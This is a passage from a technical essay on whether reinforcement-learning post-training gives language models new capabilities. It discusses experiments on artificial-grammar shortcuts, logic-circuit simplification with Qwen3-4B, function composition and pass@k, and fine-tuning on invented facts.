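The pretrained model's training text may have included similar combinations, so Yuan and colleagues cannot be certain that theirs were new to the model. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by pretraining a small transformer on an artificial grammar. Its rules let the model replace one string with another, for example "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". The pretraining data contained only chains of these single replacements. In the next stage, the model had to reduce a long string to one letter and was rewarded only for reaching the right letter in an acceptable format.

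The output was limited to 256 tokens, which was too short to solve the harder problems one replacement at a time. The model had to find shortcuts, such as going from "bae" straight to "a". On the two hardest groups, each with 16 problems, the base model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts per problem, while the trained model solved problems from both groups within 16 attempts. Valid shortcuts started to become more common after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single replacements by about iteration 12,500, which suggests that a short run would have missed them.

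Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained the model by imitation, keeping its successful attempts and tuning on them. This worked faster at first but then stalled, because many successful attempts contained invalid steps, which the model copied. Their form of reinforcement learning compares attempts at the same problem. If s of G attempts succeed, and a certain step occurs in a of the successes and b of the failures, training changes the frequency of that step roughly in proportion to

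a/s − b/(G − s).

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, and an invalid step occurs in one of the successes and five of the six failures. The value is 1/2 − 5/6, or −0.33, so the step becomes rarer. Imitation would tune the model only on the two successes, including the one with the invalid step.

The shortcuts still never became established if the single replacements had rarely followed one another in the pretraining text, even when the replacements were just as frequent overall. Abdulsalam and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning built the procedures from components the base model already had.

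They repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, which first learned to simplify logic circuits one gate at a time. On four levels of problems too long for that method, the model rarely succeeded in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each level within 16 attempts, always with at least one valid shortcut. On seven of nine suitable circuits, it also applied a shortcut that training had never required. That shortcut uses a standard rule of logic, which Qwen3-4B may well have known from pretraining. The gates had unfamiliar names to make that knowledge less likely to help, but training could still have connected the names to the rule.

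The output limit makes both experiments harder to interpret. The base models failed because their method needed more output than the limit allowed, and they might have solved many of the same problems with a higher limit. If a capability is a mapping from problems to answers, the models may already have had it, and training taught them to compute the answers in fewer steps. The shortcuts are still new procedures, at least in the grammar experiment, where the researchers knew all the text the model had been trained on.

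#### Is a combination a new capability?

Yuan and colleagues' model is better described as having learned one general skill, passing the result of one function to the next. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* likewise attributes the gains of reinforcement learning on unfamiliar tasks to new combinations of familiar steps. Under Jain and colleagues' definition, g(f(x)) is a different capability from f or g. But a model that knows 20 functions could combine them into 400 ordered pairs and 8,000 triples, and it would be strange to credit training with thousands of new capabilities.

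The formula also describes a wrapper, but Jain and colleagues' g is a small transformation that fine-tuning adds, while here g existed beforehand and may be complicated. How much the network has to change depends on whether the model combines the functions in its written output or internally. If it writes down f(x) and then applies g to the result, fine-tuning only has to get it to write intermediate results, which selection could do. If it gives the final answer at once, fine-tuning has to build an internal connection from f to g, which would be a modest form of construction. Pass@k cannot distinguish these cases, because it counts correct answers however the model reached them.

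### New facts

There is less doubt about what the base model lacked when the facts are invented, because it cannot work out, for example, a randomly assigned birthday. It can still guess. A random day of the year is right one time in 365, so guessing alone gives a pass@256 of about 50 per cent, and a high pass@k for facts is therefore not evidence that the model knows them. The test has to be whether the model gives the right date on a single attempt much more often than chance.

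Fine-tuned models can pass that test, as the experiments with invented birthdays and biographies showed. A random date carries about 8.5 bits, so a model that learns 1,000 of them must store more than a kilobyte of new information in its weights. No simple transformation of what the base model knew could supply those dates. But the model may look them up using a procedure it learned in pretraining, which had already taught it to connect people with their details. Learning new facts therefore contradicts the view that fine-tuning adds no knowledge, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning builds new procedures.

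Facts learned in fine-tuning may also be easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining, since two of Deeb and Roger's unlearning methods seemed to delete only the former. The low German score in the multilingual unlearning experiment suggested that facts learned in fine-tuning can be tied to the languages in which the model learned them.
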